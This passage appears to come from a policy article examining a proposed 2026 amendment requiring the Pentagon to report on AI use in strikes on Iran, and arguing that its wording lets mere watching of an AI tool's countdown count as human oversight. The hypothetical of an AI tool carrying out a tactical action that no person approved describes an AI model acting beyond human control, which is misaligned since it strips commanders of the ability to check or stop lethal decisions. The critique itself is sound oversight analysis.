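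*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Ansari, 2026), proposed in June, would require the Pentagon to report on AI in the Iran strikes. The Pentagon would have to describe any errors and determine whether an AI tool had made tactical decisions "without direct, real-time intervention, oversight, or confirmation" by a member of the armed forces. If an officer had watched the countdown to an AI tool's action and nobody had stopped it, the Pentagon could truthfully answer no, because watching could count as "oversight" even though nobody had approved the action.

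Ansari did not ask for review times, override rates or the number of reviewers on each shift. The Pentagon has a fair reason not to publish those figures, because an enemy could use them to work out how many decoys would overwhelm a targeting cell. But the figures could go in the classified annex that the proposal allows.
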